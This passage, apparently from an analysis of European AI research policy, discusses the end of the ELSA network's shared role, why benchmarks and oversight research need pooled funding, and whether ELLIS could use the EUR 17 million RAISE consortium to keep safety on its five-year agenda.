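The first reading fits established researchers best. Mario Fritz's group at CISPA doesn't need ELSA's name to study attacks on language models, and the Helsinki group has Finnish funding for its work on privacy. The second reading fits the tasks that members shared. A good public benchmark helps every laboratory, but not enough for any of them to want to maintain it alone. The same applies to grants for small companies, and to research on oversight that needs lawyers, engineers and the people who will use the system.

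ELLIS could bring the money and the community back together through RAISE. ELLIS has publicly supported the initiative, and Oliver Stegle, a member of its board, called for ELLIS and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory to be recognised as "key aggregators" of European AI research. If ELLIS institutes are in the winning consortium, former ELSA members could help write its five-year agenda and include safety in it. The Commission allowed this but did not require it, so the consortium could spend the whole EUR 17 million on making AI more capable.
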